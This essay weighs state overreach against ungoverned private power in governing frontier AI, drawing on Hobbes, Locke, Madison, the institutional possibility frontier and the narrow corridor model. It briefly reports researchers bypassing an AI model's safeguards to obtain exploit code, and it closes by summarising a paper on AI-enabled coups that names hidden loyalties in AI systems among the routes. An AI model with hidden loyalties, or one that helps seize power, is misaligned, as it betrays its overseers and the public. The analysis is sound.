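# Strong states and ungoverned power: choosing between two dangers in governing transformative technology

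## Two dangers in governing a powerful technology

A transformative technology is one powerful enough to change who can coerce, supply or govern whom. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example so far, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming another. A country with such a technology must decide who controls it, and it faces two dangers. If the state is strong enough to command the technology and the companies that own it, the people who run the state may use that strength against their own citizens. If the state is too weak, private owners may hold unaccountable power or come to direct the state. Political philosophers debated an older version of this problem in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when it concerned armies, taxes and courts. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them, has made the problem practical again.

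### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which is why governments care who can use it. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

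This began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported a senior official's view that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the bypass was narrow. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, though it ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product.

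If the government was right, a private company had released a dangerous tool to a very large public on its own judgment, and only the state's power to command stopped it. If the government was wrong, officials shut down a commercial product on a Friday evening, without explanation, under a law that may not apply. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that it is unsettled whether export rules cover a foreigner's use of a model on American servers, since the software never leaves the country. The order also came three months after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his own argument does not depend on it.

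The episode can also be read, less obviously, as capture, in which a private interest steers public rules or agencies towards its own ends and away from the public interest. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary, and it is unclear whether any third party checked them before the government acted. If nobody did, one company's unverified claim was enough to turn the state against another company, which Rasser regards as capture.

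Washington has been improvising since. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted legal power to block model releases, along with a duty of care for AI companies. A month later the administration had its own framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described as de facto licensing. The government had shown that it could command a frontier company, but because it had not published the framework, outsiders could not tell which models it covered or what rule the government would follow next time.

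### Sovereignty, accountability and ungoverned power

A sovereign has final authority in a territory, which means it can overrule everyone else there and nobody there can lawfully overrule it. A state has strong sovereignty over a technology when it can override every private actor over the technology's development and use. Democracies and dictatorships can both have strong sovereignty, but they differ in accountability. People who hold power are accountable if others can make them explain what they do, and can punish or replace them for it. Authoritarian consolidation is the process by which those who hold state power remove the checks on it and the means of replacing them. The worry is that strong sovereignty makes consolidation easier, because officials who can override every company can also override the companies, newspapers and universities that oppose them.

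Ungoverned power is power over others that no law, election, court or rival can effectively check. Dictators have it, but in disputes over technology the term mostly refers to the power of private owners. People often confuse it with capture and with the absence of rule, but each problem calls for a different response. A company can have ungoverned power even under a working state, whose police guard its buildings and whose courts enforce its contracts, if it can still do what it likes with the technology. Under capture, officials have ample power but use it to serve the wrong people. Where rule is absent, nobody can enforce much.

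The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a common example of absent rule. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to score the strength of state and society over the histories of various countries, and gave the Congo about 3.2 for both. Colombia, whose state has often existed more on paper than in practice, scored 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 instead moved towards a state that dominates society. These scores are rough. The AI's history of the Congo places Mobutu's regime before independence in 1960, though he seized lasting power in 1965. But the broad contrast between a missing state and a despotic one does not depend on the exact scores.

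Companies in the United States decide for themselves what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) takes this as evidence that state authority no longer matches the sources of power. But the state still limits who can train such models through its export controls on advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, so whether the state used its power depended on who held office.

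Extending the law may help when it does not reach an owner, but if the owner already steers the agency that applies the law, strengthening the agency also strengthens the owner. Where no working state exists, there is no agency to strengthen. Each danger can also worsen the other, which can make it hard to say whether a country's citizens have too much state or too little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives the example of three large AI companies that gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance.

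### Hobbes, Locke and Madison

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for a strong sovereign in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 in the aftermath of the English Civil War. He argues that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone can therefore hope to take what others have, and everyone has reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, much as bad weather means more than a single shower. Promises cannot end it, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People can escape only by handing their combined strength to a sovereign, either one man or one assembly.

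This sovereign's power is nearly unlimited. In the later chapters of *Leviathan*, the subjects make their agreement with each other and not with the sovereign, so he cannot break it and they may not punish or depose him. Hobbes also thinks it is unsafe to divide the sovereign's powers, because courts are useless without an army to enforce their judgments, and an army is useless without taxes. He blames the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons each held a share of these powers.

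Hobbes anticipated the complaint that subjects would live at the mercy of one man's passions. He argued that the worst any government does to the people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. He added that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". But he thought the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects.

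On this view, a private owner of a decisive weapon is intolerable. Hobbes held that whoever commands the armed forces is sovereign, even without any other title. If a country needed a company's technology for its defense and the state could not overrule the company, the company would already hold part of the sovereignty, and Hobbes expected divided sovereignty to end in war.

John Locke, writing a generation later, agreed that people need a common power over them but denied that an absolute ruler provides one. People leave the state of nature, he argued, to gain a judge to whom anyone can appeal, and nobody can appeal against an absolute prince. The prince and his subjects therefore remain in the state of nature with each other, and the subjects are worse off than before because they have lost the right to judge and defend their own case. Locke granted that absolute rulers keep order among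 their subjects, but said they do so for their own profit, as a farmer stops his animals from hurting one another. He compared people who accept such a ruler for protection from their neighbours to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

Locke asks whether anyone can do as they please while the people they harm have no appeal on earth, and he applies this test to every member of society. A company that nobody can sue, regulate or outvote fails it just as a king does, so the argument does not defend private owners against the state.

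Much of the disagreement between Hobbes and Locke is about facts. Hobbes thought that self-interest would restrain rulers and that divided power would not hold. Locke thought that a man who was insolent and injurious in the woods would be no better on a throne. Hobbes's comparison with civil war is fairly persuasive against complaints about taxes, but much less so against rulers who killed their own subjects by the million, as several did in the twentieth century. The record on divided power is more mixed. The United States, which divides power on principle, has had one civil war in more than two centuries, and either side could cite that as evidence.

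*The Federalist No. 51*, a newspaper essay published in February 1788 in support of the proposed American constitution, addresses both dangers. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison each claimed to have written it, and the textual evidence favors Madison. He argues that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He considers elections the main way to control the government, but says experience has shown that "auxiliary precautions" are also needed. He proposes giving the people in each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others, and dividing power again between the federal government and the states. He also expects a large country to contain so many different interests that a majority could seldom combine for an unjust purpose.

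Madison thought private domination could continue under a government. If a stronger faction can easily unite and oppress a weaker one, he writes, "anarchy may as truly be said to reign" as in a state of nature. An authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, could protect the weak, but Madison calls this cure precarious because such an authority may side with the oppressors or turn on everybody. The same objection applies to curing private power over AI by making the state answerable to no one. Madison's own cure is also vulnerable, because it needs the rival powers to stay roughly matched. If one branch of government gains sole use of a technology that the others cannot resist, their ambition will do little to restrain it.

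### What a transformative technology adds

AI most directly threatens Hobbes's second reply to his critics, that rulers need vigorous subjects. States have relied on their citizens for labor, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) follows the historian Charles Tilly in treating this reliance as a key reason why states became more inclusive, and suggests that it may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. If AI can do the work and the fighting, rulers have less need to care what citizens think. States that do not need to tax are a partial precedent. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Any claim about how far AI will replace citizens is a forecast, but the argument seems right about the direction. It applies to companies too, since a company that needs few employees has few people who could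 refuse an order.

Ownership is also concentrated, which is a problem for Madison's reliance on many competing interests. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that frontier AI increasingly depends on a handful of large cloud companies for training, deployment and security monitoring, so developers, cloud providers and governments may share control over a release. Amazon's part in the June shutdown fits this. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to gain political and economic power, lobby against restraint, and perhaps use their own systems to sway the public. It cites one documented case of the last so far, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

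Courts and elections are slow checks on a government that acts quickly. The June order came three days after the release, and the first lawsuit against it came eleven days after that, when only a week of the shutdown remained. A government that must act within days will want broad emergency powers, and the same speed will make it hard for outsiders to catch an abuse of those powers in time.

The stakes are also larger, and they may extend across borders. *The Closing Window* argues that catastrophically dangerous AI built in any country would threaten every country. Hobbes was comparing bad government with civil war, and societies have survived both. They might not get a second chance if a technology killed a large part of the population or kept a set of rulers in office indefinitely.

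### Two questions

Hobbes thought that people had to choose between the two dangers, while Madison thought that a good constitution could reduce both. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) builds an economic model on the idea that a state with enough power to control disorder also has enough for dictatorial abuse. If that is always true, any gain in safety from private owners means some loss of safety from the state. If it is only sometimes true, a lot depends on how institutions are designed. Rasser's proposal for a security review agency, with legal limits and protections against capture, is an attempt to restrain both Anthropic and the Commerce Department with one set of rules.

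The other question is which failure a society could undo. Even if the choice is unavoidable, risking the larger harm may be better if it is easier to reverse. Hobbes assumed that some people would survive a civil war and could set up a state again, while Locke assumed that oppressed people would notice their condition and look for a remedy. A powerful enough technology could make either assumption false, and there is no particular reason to expect it to threaten both equally.

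## Whether controlling disorder must cost freedom

Djankov and colleagues draw the choice between the two dangers, which they call disorder and dictatorship, as a curve. Disorder means losses that private actors inflict on people and their property, through murder, theft, broken agreements or monopoly pricing. Dictatorship means losses that people inflict using state power, through murder, confiscation or abusive regulation. By this definition every country has some dictatorship, including a democracy where the worst that officials do is harass shopkeepers.

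### The institutional possibility frontier

The horizontal axis of the graph shows the losses from dictatorship, and the vertical axis shows the losses from disorder. Both are zero in an imaginary society where everyone's property is perfectly secure. A court system or a regulatory agency is a point on the graph, since it fails to prevent some private harm and does some harm of its own. The institutional possibility frontier is the curve that shows the least disorder a society can reach at each level of dictatorship.

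The curve slopes downwards because a state with more power can suppress more private harm. It is also convex, bowing in towards the corner where both losses are zero. A few judges and constables prevent a lot of violence in a country with almost no government, and they cannot do much damage themselves. But if the state already watches everybody, another thousand inspectors prevent very little and add to the abuse.

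To find the best point on the curve, Djankov and colleagues add a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. Every point on the line has the same total loss, because moving along it trades one unit of disorder for one unit of dictatorship. Lines nearer the corner have smaller totals, so a society does best where the lowest line it can reach just touches the curve. There, a little more state power would do as much harm as it prevented. Both dangers remain at that point, so a country with some crime and some official abuse is not necessarily making a mistake.

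Some societies have a better curve to choose from. Djankov and colleagues call this advantage civic capital, by which they mean roughly people's ability to cooperate. Sweden has enough of it to get decent results from either laissez-faire or something close to socialism. In Albania, they wrote in 2003, property would remain insecure even with a perfect balance. Education, inequality, ethnic conflict and colonial history all affect civic capital. The curve also differs between activities within a country. Diamond traders deal with each other repeatedly and have similar resources, so they keep order with little help from the state. People who buy newly issued shares from strangers need much more of that help.

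### Four strategies and the Progressive Era

Djankov and colleagues place four strategies for controlling business along the curve, in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private litigation, regulation and state ownership. They illustrate the strategies with the sale of shares, where the aim is to make companies tell investors the truth.

Under market discipline, the state does nothing, so no official has any power to abuse. A company tells the truth because it will want to raise money again, but a fraudster who needs the money only once has no such reason. Private litigation lets cheated investors sue. This gives judges some power, though the government seldom has an interest in who wins. Litigation works badly when one side can hire much better lawyers, drag out the case, or bribe or threaten the court.

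Regulation gives an agency the power to write disclosure rules, inspect the books and punish violations. Regulators can be experts and can act before anyone loses money, but they can also use their powers for political ends or to benefit the industry. State ownership goes furthest, with the government itself inspecting and selling the shares. Djankov and colleagues think it has a miserable record in most businesses, but they accept it where weaker forms of control fail. Armies and police forces are examples, as are prisons, because inmates cannot choose another provider and have few rights to enforce in court.

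Societies can mix these strategies. A government can write a rule and leave private citizens to enforce it in court, which is often cheaper than either pure litigation or a full agency. For example, under a disclosure rule, an investor suing a company has to prove only that it left out a fact it was legally required to disclose. The rule also leaves the judge less discretion, which makes the judge harder to bribe. The general advice is to use a stronger strategy only when the weaker ones fail. Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is most compelling when the two sides are very unequal, as they are when most people deal with a frontier AI company.

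Their main example of a society moving towards more state power is the United States between 1887, when Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, and 1917, when the country entered the First World War. Before the Civil War, people who went to court were fairly equal, so private lawsuits worked tolerably well. Railroads and giant firms then arose, and they maimed workers and passengers, ruined competitors and sometimes poisoned customers. By hiring better lawyers and bribing judges and legislators, their owners could overwhelm anyone who sued. In the model, the frontier moved outwards, which made every available choice worse than before. It also tilted, so a small increase in state power now prevented more private harm. Regulatory agencies took over control of railroad prices, food and drug safety, workplace safety and much else.

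Regulation can therefore be the right response even if both dangers grow afterwards. Djankov and colleagues accept that disorder may have been higher after the reforms than in the mid-nineteenth century, and that official abuse rose too. They think the country was still better off than in 1880, and cite its economic and social progress during the period. This is weak evidence, because much else was changing. Some historians also see the new safety rules for factories, mines and meat-packers as an attempt by large firms to burden smaller rivals. But the example makes it plausible that a new technology can change both how much harm private owners do and how much a given increase in state power reduces disorder.

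Corruption can fall under either danger. If a factory owner bribes an inspector to ignore a dangerous machine, Djankov and colleagues count the bribe as disorder, because a private actor is escaping the law. If the inspector invents a harmful rule to collect bribes from people who want to avoid it, they count it as dictatorship. They also count it as dictatorship when a firm gets a regulator to shut out its competitors. So if Rasser is right to see capture in the June shutdown, the harm counts as dictatorship even though a private company set it off. The distinction makes sense in theory but is hard to apply, because a record of a bribe rarely shows which side proposed it.

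### An illustrative calculation

A small example with invented numbers shows how the model behaves. Let s be the state's power over some technology. Each unit of that power causes a loss of m, so the loss from dictatorship is ms. The loss from disorder is k/s, where k measures how dangerous private actors are. The total loss is then

ms + k/s.

More state power raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where one more unit of power adds as much loss as it removes, so m = k/s². This gives s = √(k/m) and a total loss of 2√(km).

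| Private danger (k) | Harm per unit of state power (m) | Best level of state power (s) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 64 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 64 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

Suppose a new technology makes private actors four times as dangerous, so that k rises from 16 to 64. The best level of state power doubles from 4 to 8, and the loss doubles too. Now suppose the technology also makes each unit of state power four times as harmful, perhaps because officials can use it for surveillance. The best level of state power falls back to its original level of 4, but the loss rises to 32. A technology that multiplies both dangers by the same factor therefore makes life worse without justifying a stronger state.

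This conclusion does not depend on the particular formula, whose one artificial feature is that the two losses are always equal at the best point. Multiplying both losses by the same number multiplies the total at every level of state power, so the total is still lowest at the same level. The claim that AI is extremely dangerous therefore does not, by itself, justify a stronger state. The argument also needs the premise that AI adds more to the danger from private actors than to the danger from officials, and people who make it often leave that premise out.

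Attending to only one danger increases the loss. In the last row of the table, a society that noticed the increase in private danger but missed the increase in official danger would choose s = 8 and lose 40 instead of 32. A society that made the opposite mistake would choose s = 2 and also lose 40.

### What the curve assumes

The graph works only if both kinds of loss can be measured in a common unit. Djankov and colleagues call this unit "social losses", but they do not say how many overcharged customers equal one political prisoner. Drawing the 45-degree line requires an answer to that question. A follower of Locke might count harm by the state double, because its victims have nobody to appeal to. In the example with k = 64 and m = 1, doubling the weight on state harm lowers the best level of state power from 8 to about 5.7. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still want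 different levels of state power. Adding up losses also hides who suffers them, so the persecution of a small minority might barely change the total.

The assumption that the curve is convex could also fail. During the world wars, Germany, Britain and the United States ran much of their economies by command, and patriotism made people unusually willing to cooperate. The curve may have bent inwards for a time at its dictatorial end. A society with such a curve could have two good arrangements, one fairly free and one under command, with worse ones in between. If it changed only by small steps, it could then settle on the worse of the two. The bend is unlikely to outlast the war, so if a government takes wartime powers over AI, they may work well at first and badly later.

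Djankov and colleagues treat the curve as fixed in the short run, at least for questions about controlling business, but they also list ways technology moves it. Larger and faster transactions give private actors more opportunities to take from others, and better tools of repression change how much dictatorship it takes to reduce disorder. AI may do both in the time it takes to pass a law. Choosing a point on the curve can also move the curve. A government that closes newspapers and breaks up associations destroys some of the civic capital that Djankov and colleagues take as given. In their model, a society can also later leave any point on the curve, which is doubtful for some outcomes.

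Civic capital is a vague idea, as its inventors admit. Not all cooperation helps, since close ties within a gang make it better at robbing everyone else. Lokshin (2015), in *Total Factor Productivity and the Institutional Possibility Frontier*, tries to define the curve's position more firmly by linking it to total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its measured inputs do not explain. In the paper's simulated economy, a government sets the tax rate and decides how much of the budget to invest and how much officials may pocket. As productivity rises, more policies lead to long-run growth, and the policies that suit officials move closer to those that suit owners of capital. The conflict between the two dangers might then be milder in a more productive society. Lokshin calls the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out any effect of technology on coercion, so it is only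 mildly encouraging about AI.

The most important assumption here is that societies choose efficiently, and Djankov and colleagues themselves give a lot of evidence against it. Many countries inherited their legal systems from colonial powers. Across 63 countries, those that heavily regulate the hiring of workers also tend to require many steps to start a business and to have formal, complicated procedures for collecting on a bounced check, with correlations of about 0.6. This pattern would be rather surprising if each country had found the best solution for each activity. Countries that regulate new businesses more also tend to have larger unofficial economies, with no measurable gain in product quality. Rulers choose institutions that keep them in power, and some private owners prefer disorder. Djankov and colleagues cite research finding that Russian oligarchs in the 1990s favored weak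 institutions because they could make more money that way.

A society that has chosen badly lies above its frontier and can reduce one danger without increasing the other. Djankov and colleagues recommend that poor countries deregulate the entry of new firms because they expect this to reduce official abuse without adding much disorder. Publishing the criteria Washington uses to decide whether to block an AI model would probably be a similar improvement, since it would restrain officials without making a dangerous model much harder to stop. A society has to accept more of one danger to reduce the other only when it has used up improvements of this kind, and nobody has measured how far any country is from that point.

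### Two kinds of state power

The frontier model puts all the powers of a state on one scale. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) argues that people use "state power" to mean two different things. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann imagines a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded if they are at hand. Her despotic power is unlimited, but she has little infrastructural power, so people out of her sight have little to fear.

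Combining the two powers gives four types of state. A feudal state has little of either, and governs through lords, clergy and towns that have their own resources. An imperial state, such as ancient Rome, has great despotic power but can do little in the provinces without local help. An authoritarian state has a lot of both powers, and Mann puts Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union close to this type. Mann calls modern capitalist democracies bureaucratic states, which are "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". They can tax wages at the source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day, but their leaders cannot simply kill their opponents or seize their property.

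If Mann is right, a state can become much better at enforcing rules without its rulers gaining any freedom to ignore society. This fits the historical pattern, in which infrastructural power has grown over the long run, especially since industrialization, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Mann also thinks that twentieth-century authoritarian states probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power. Neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

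The frontier model can represent part of this idea. Effective checks on officials would reduce m, the harm that each unit of state power does. If k is 64 and better checks reduce m from 4 to 1, the total loss falls from 32 to 16, and the best level of state power rises from 4 to 8. People who want the state to control AI companies therefore have a reason to want strong courts and legislatures. The same checks should make a stronger state more acceptable to people who fear it.

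But despotic and infrastructural power may not be independent in practice. Mann notes that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. Capitalist democracies are weak against dominant groups but strong against a single person who has lost a benefit or been refused citizenship. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* also raises the possibility that states use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially during a war. The connections to society that give a state infrastructural power also give companies and citizens' groups ways to contest its actions, so more of this power could either strengthen or limit despotic power.

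Techniques of control also pass between states and private organizations. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of temple and state officials, and later strengthened traders and small city-states that rivaled the despotic empires. Soviet surveillance and accounting systems resembled methods that capitalist firms had pioneered. Mann concludes that virtually no technique of power necessarily belongs to the state or to society. This evidence suggests that keeping a surveillance technology in private hands does not reliably keep it from a government.

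### The narrow corridor

Mann's distinction allows for states that are both capable and restrained, but does not explain how they arise. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson proposed an explanation in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. As MIT News summarized it, liberal democracies lie between lawlessness and authoritarianism, and liberty survives there only while society keeps mobilizing to constrain the state. The corridor is the range in which neither the state nor society overwhelms the other.

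Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn this idea into a formal model with two players. One is the elite that controls the state, and the other is society. Each has a stock of strength between 0 and 1. The state's strength consists of such things as the ability to collect taxes and administer laws, and society's strength is its ability to organize and act together. Both stocks wear away unless their owners keep investing in them. The two sides then fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite win if

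s ≥ x + σ,

where s is the strength of the state, x is the strength of society, and σ is luck. Luck is equally likely to favor either side, and small amounts of it are more likely than large ones.

Extra strength is worth most when the two sides are closely matched, because a small advantage then often decides the result. For the same reason, political parties spend far more on close races than on hopeless ones. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that strength costs more to build from a low base. A government with no trained tax collectors has to recruit, pay and supervise a whole service before it can raise much money, but can expand the service fairly cheaply afterwards.

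Under these assumptions a country ends up in one of three stable conditions. If the elite start well ahead, society gives up investing and its strength falls to zero. The elite then have little reason to build further, so the result is a despotic state that stops short of its full strength. If society starts well ahead, the opposite happens and the result is a weak state. If the two are roughly matched, each keeps investing because the other does, and both reach full strength. Acemoglu and Robinson call this an inclusive state. It ends up stronger than a despotic state, which contradicts the common belief that a country must first build a powerful state and can add democracy later.

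A stronger state can lead to more freedom or less, depending on how powerful the state and society were relative to each other beforehand. Suppose a foreign threat or a new military technology strengthens the state by the same amount in several countries. Where the state was weak, the increase may bring it into balance with society and start a long period in which both grow stronger. Where the two were already balanced, the same increase may put the elite so far ahead that society stops competing.

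Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three conditions with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. In 1600, Switzerland and Brandenburg (the core of the later Prussian state) belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and had inherited similar institutions. Brandenburg had the stronger and more centralized government, and Prussia became despotic. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous, with a history of clans and feuds. The Swiss cantons had the beginnings of a state in 1600, while Montenegro had none and built nothing stronger than a powerless theocracy until the twentieth century. The cases show how small early differences might grow, but they are not much of a test, since Acemoglu and Robinson picked three countries with very different outcomes and then looked for a difference that fit those outcomes.

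The inclusive state in the formal model is also less favorable to citizens than its name suggests. When the two sides are equally strong, the elite still win half the conflicts and take everything when they win. In the simplest version, where the country's income is fixed, the inclusive state is more wasteful than despotism because both sides keep investing in strength that cancels out, whereas under despotism only the elite invest. To show that people are better off in an inclusive state, one has to add an assumption that doesn't follow from the contest, either that strength on both sides makes the country more productive or that liberty is valuable in itself. Both assumptions seem reasonable.

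### Objections to the corridor

Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, admires the book's sweep but thinks that "state" and "society" are too broad and that its thesis has to account for counterexamples. This breadth is a serious problem for disputes over AI, because it is unclear where a frontier company belongs. Under the book's model, Anthropic's resources count as part of society's strength when the company resists the Pentagon, although most citizens have no say over it. A company that captured its regulator would belong to the elite. A country could therefore look balanced because its government and its technology companies were evenly matched, while ordinary people had little influence on either.

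In *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, McCloskey objects to their enthusiasm for an ever bigger state so long as something "cages" it. McCloskey also accuses them of confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones, and of neglecting ideas, above all liberalism, which McCloskey credits with making the modern world. The complaint about conditions seems right. Balance may be necessary for liberty and still not produce it, since two evenly matched sides can also fight a civil war, as Hobbes expected. The formal model rules this out by assuming that winning a conflict brings income but does not let the winner destroy the loser's strength. Real rulers who win often ban parties, jail organizers and take over courts, which is how authoritarian consolidation usually works.

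East Asia is also a difficulty, because South Korea, Singapore and China all built capable states under authoritarian or semi-authoritarian governments. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that their claim concerns the long run, in which inclusive states should end up with more capacity. But they don't say how long the long run is, so it is hard to say when China would count against them. South Korea became a democracy after decades of authoritarian rule. Acemoglu and Robinson expect such a transition to become harder the longer a country stays on the despotic path, so they think an inclusive state will be very hard to build in China.

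The most direct test of the theory so far is *The Expansive Corridor* (Murphy and O'Reilly, 2023), which used a historical dataset to trace the strength of state and society in each country and checked whether a balance between the two predicted later improvements in both. The paper found very little evidence that balance did. The result may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring balance, which requires putting the strength of a state and of a society on the same scale. The AI-generated scores for Colombia's state and society have this problem too, since nobody knows whether two such numbers amount to a balance. Still, the theory needs a way to recognize balance, and until it has one, the historical cases provide only weak evidence.

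### How to tell the two models apart

The frontier model implies that, with civic capital held constant, more state power brings more official abuse in every country. Countries differ only in how much abuse accompanies a given reduction in private harm. The corridor model implies that abuse can rise or fall, depending on the initial balance of power between state and society. A good test would therefore compare countries where society was strong with countries where it was weak before a sudden increase in state power that came from outside, such as one due to a foreign threat or a new technology. Researchers would then track both private harm and official abuse for several decades.

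If the frontier model is right, private harm should fall and official abuse should rise in both groups until each settles at a new level. If the corridor model is right, the groups should diverge. Where state and society remain roughly matched, citizens would organize in response, and abuse would stop rising or even fall while the state keeps getting stronger. Where the state has pulled far ahead, society would keep getting weaker without any further push. Researchers would have to measure civic capital before the increase. Otherwise a defender of the frontier model could explain any fall in both dangers by saying the curve had moved.

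Russia hints at what such a test might find. Djankov and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the country had overshot towards disorder in the 1990s, and that under Vladimir Putin it was moving back along its frontier, with less disorder and somewhat more dictatorship. They saw this as a continuation of reform. Nothing in their model would make such a move continue past the best point, but Putin went on concentrating power for the next two decades. In the corridor model the move can continue, because a society that falls too far behind the state stops competing with it. But Russia is only one country, and this comparison is made with hindsight. Çule and Fulton (2025), in *State and social power in post-communist countries*, offer a procedure for checking the corridor's dynamics across the whole group of post-communist countries from 1996 to 2022, which is a much better basis for a judgment.

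Both models could also be right, over different periods. Officials could abuse a new emergency power to stop the release of an AI system from the day it takes effect, as the frontier model implies. Whether people are less free ten years later depends a lot on whether courts, legislatures and the public become strong enough in the meantime to contest how officials use the power. Murphy and O'Reilly's result is a reason not to assume that this will happen by itself.

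## How control of a technology can become dictatorship at home

Neither model includes the steps by which officials who control a technology become impossible to remove. In this process, called authoritarian consolidation, rulers remove checks on their power, such as independent courts, a free press and a legislature that can refuse them money. They also remove the means of replacing them, for instance by jailing rivals or rigging elections. A government that has removed only the checks can do terrible things, but voters can still throw it out.

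### What counts as consolidation

As Mann's distinction implies, a state can be very capable without consolidating power. Denmark's tax agency has records of almost everyone's income, yet Danish voters regularly change the government it works for.

Emergency government is harder to tell apart from consolidation, since it deliberately suspends some checks. A useful test is whether anyone other than the ruler can end the emergency. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, the National Assembly voted within three hours to cancel it, and he lifted it before morning. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. But by the time it ran out, the Nazis had banned every other party, and a parliament of Nazis and deputies they had invited renewed it.

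Harsh laws are not a consolidation of power so long as their opponents can win office and repeal them. In 1798 the American Congress made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, and prosecutors used the law against opposition newspapers. The opposition still won the election of 1800, and the law expired without being renewed. The case is borderline, because a law against criticizing the government makes that government harder to replace, and a harsher version might have kept the opposition out of power.

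By these tests, the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models was not a consolidation of power. The order may have been unlawful, but people could sue over it, and the government lifted it within three weeks. An unpublished licensing framework is more worrying in the long run because officials could use it to punish companies that help their opponents, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

### The people a ruler needs

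A dictator who wants to jail an opponent needs police to make the arrest, guards to run the prison and taxpayers to fund both. Any of them can refuse, and some attempts to seize power have failed when enough of them did. In March 1920, rebel troops installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor in Berlin. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and he fled within a week. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup by Soviet hardliners. The coup collapsed on its third day.

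*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways security forces restrain a government. Individual soldiers and units can refuse a particular order. A government also cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Dictators also need skilled workers. According to the paper, the education and legal rights that South Korea and Taiwan gave their people under autocracy helped make both countries democratic about two generations later.

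Refusal to obey orders is a limited safeguard, and it can help a coup as well as stop one. Kapp's troops took Berlin because the regular army would not fire on them. Refusal also fails when too few people join in. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a court-martial sent him to prison, and other units carried out the massacre. Dictators use informers, rival security services and troops recruited from far away to keep refusals isolated.

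So AI would remove a check that has often failed, people's refusal to carry out orders. But rulers have to spend heavily to guard against refusal, and the people who do this work for them expect a share of power in return. Even Stalin needed a secret police and had to worry about who ran it.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It concerns AI systems good enough to replace most of the people in a government or an army. It describes three routes, which a plotter could combine: AI workforces loyal to a leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the best systems.

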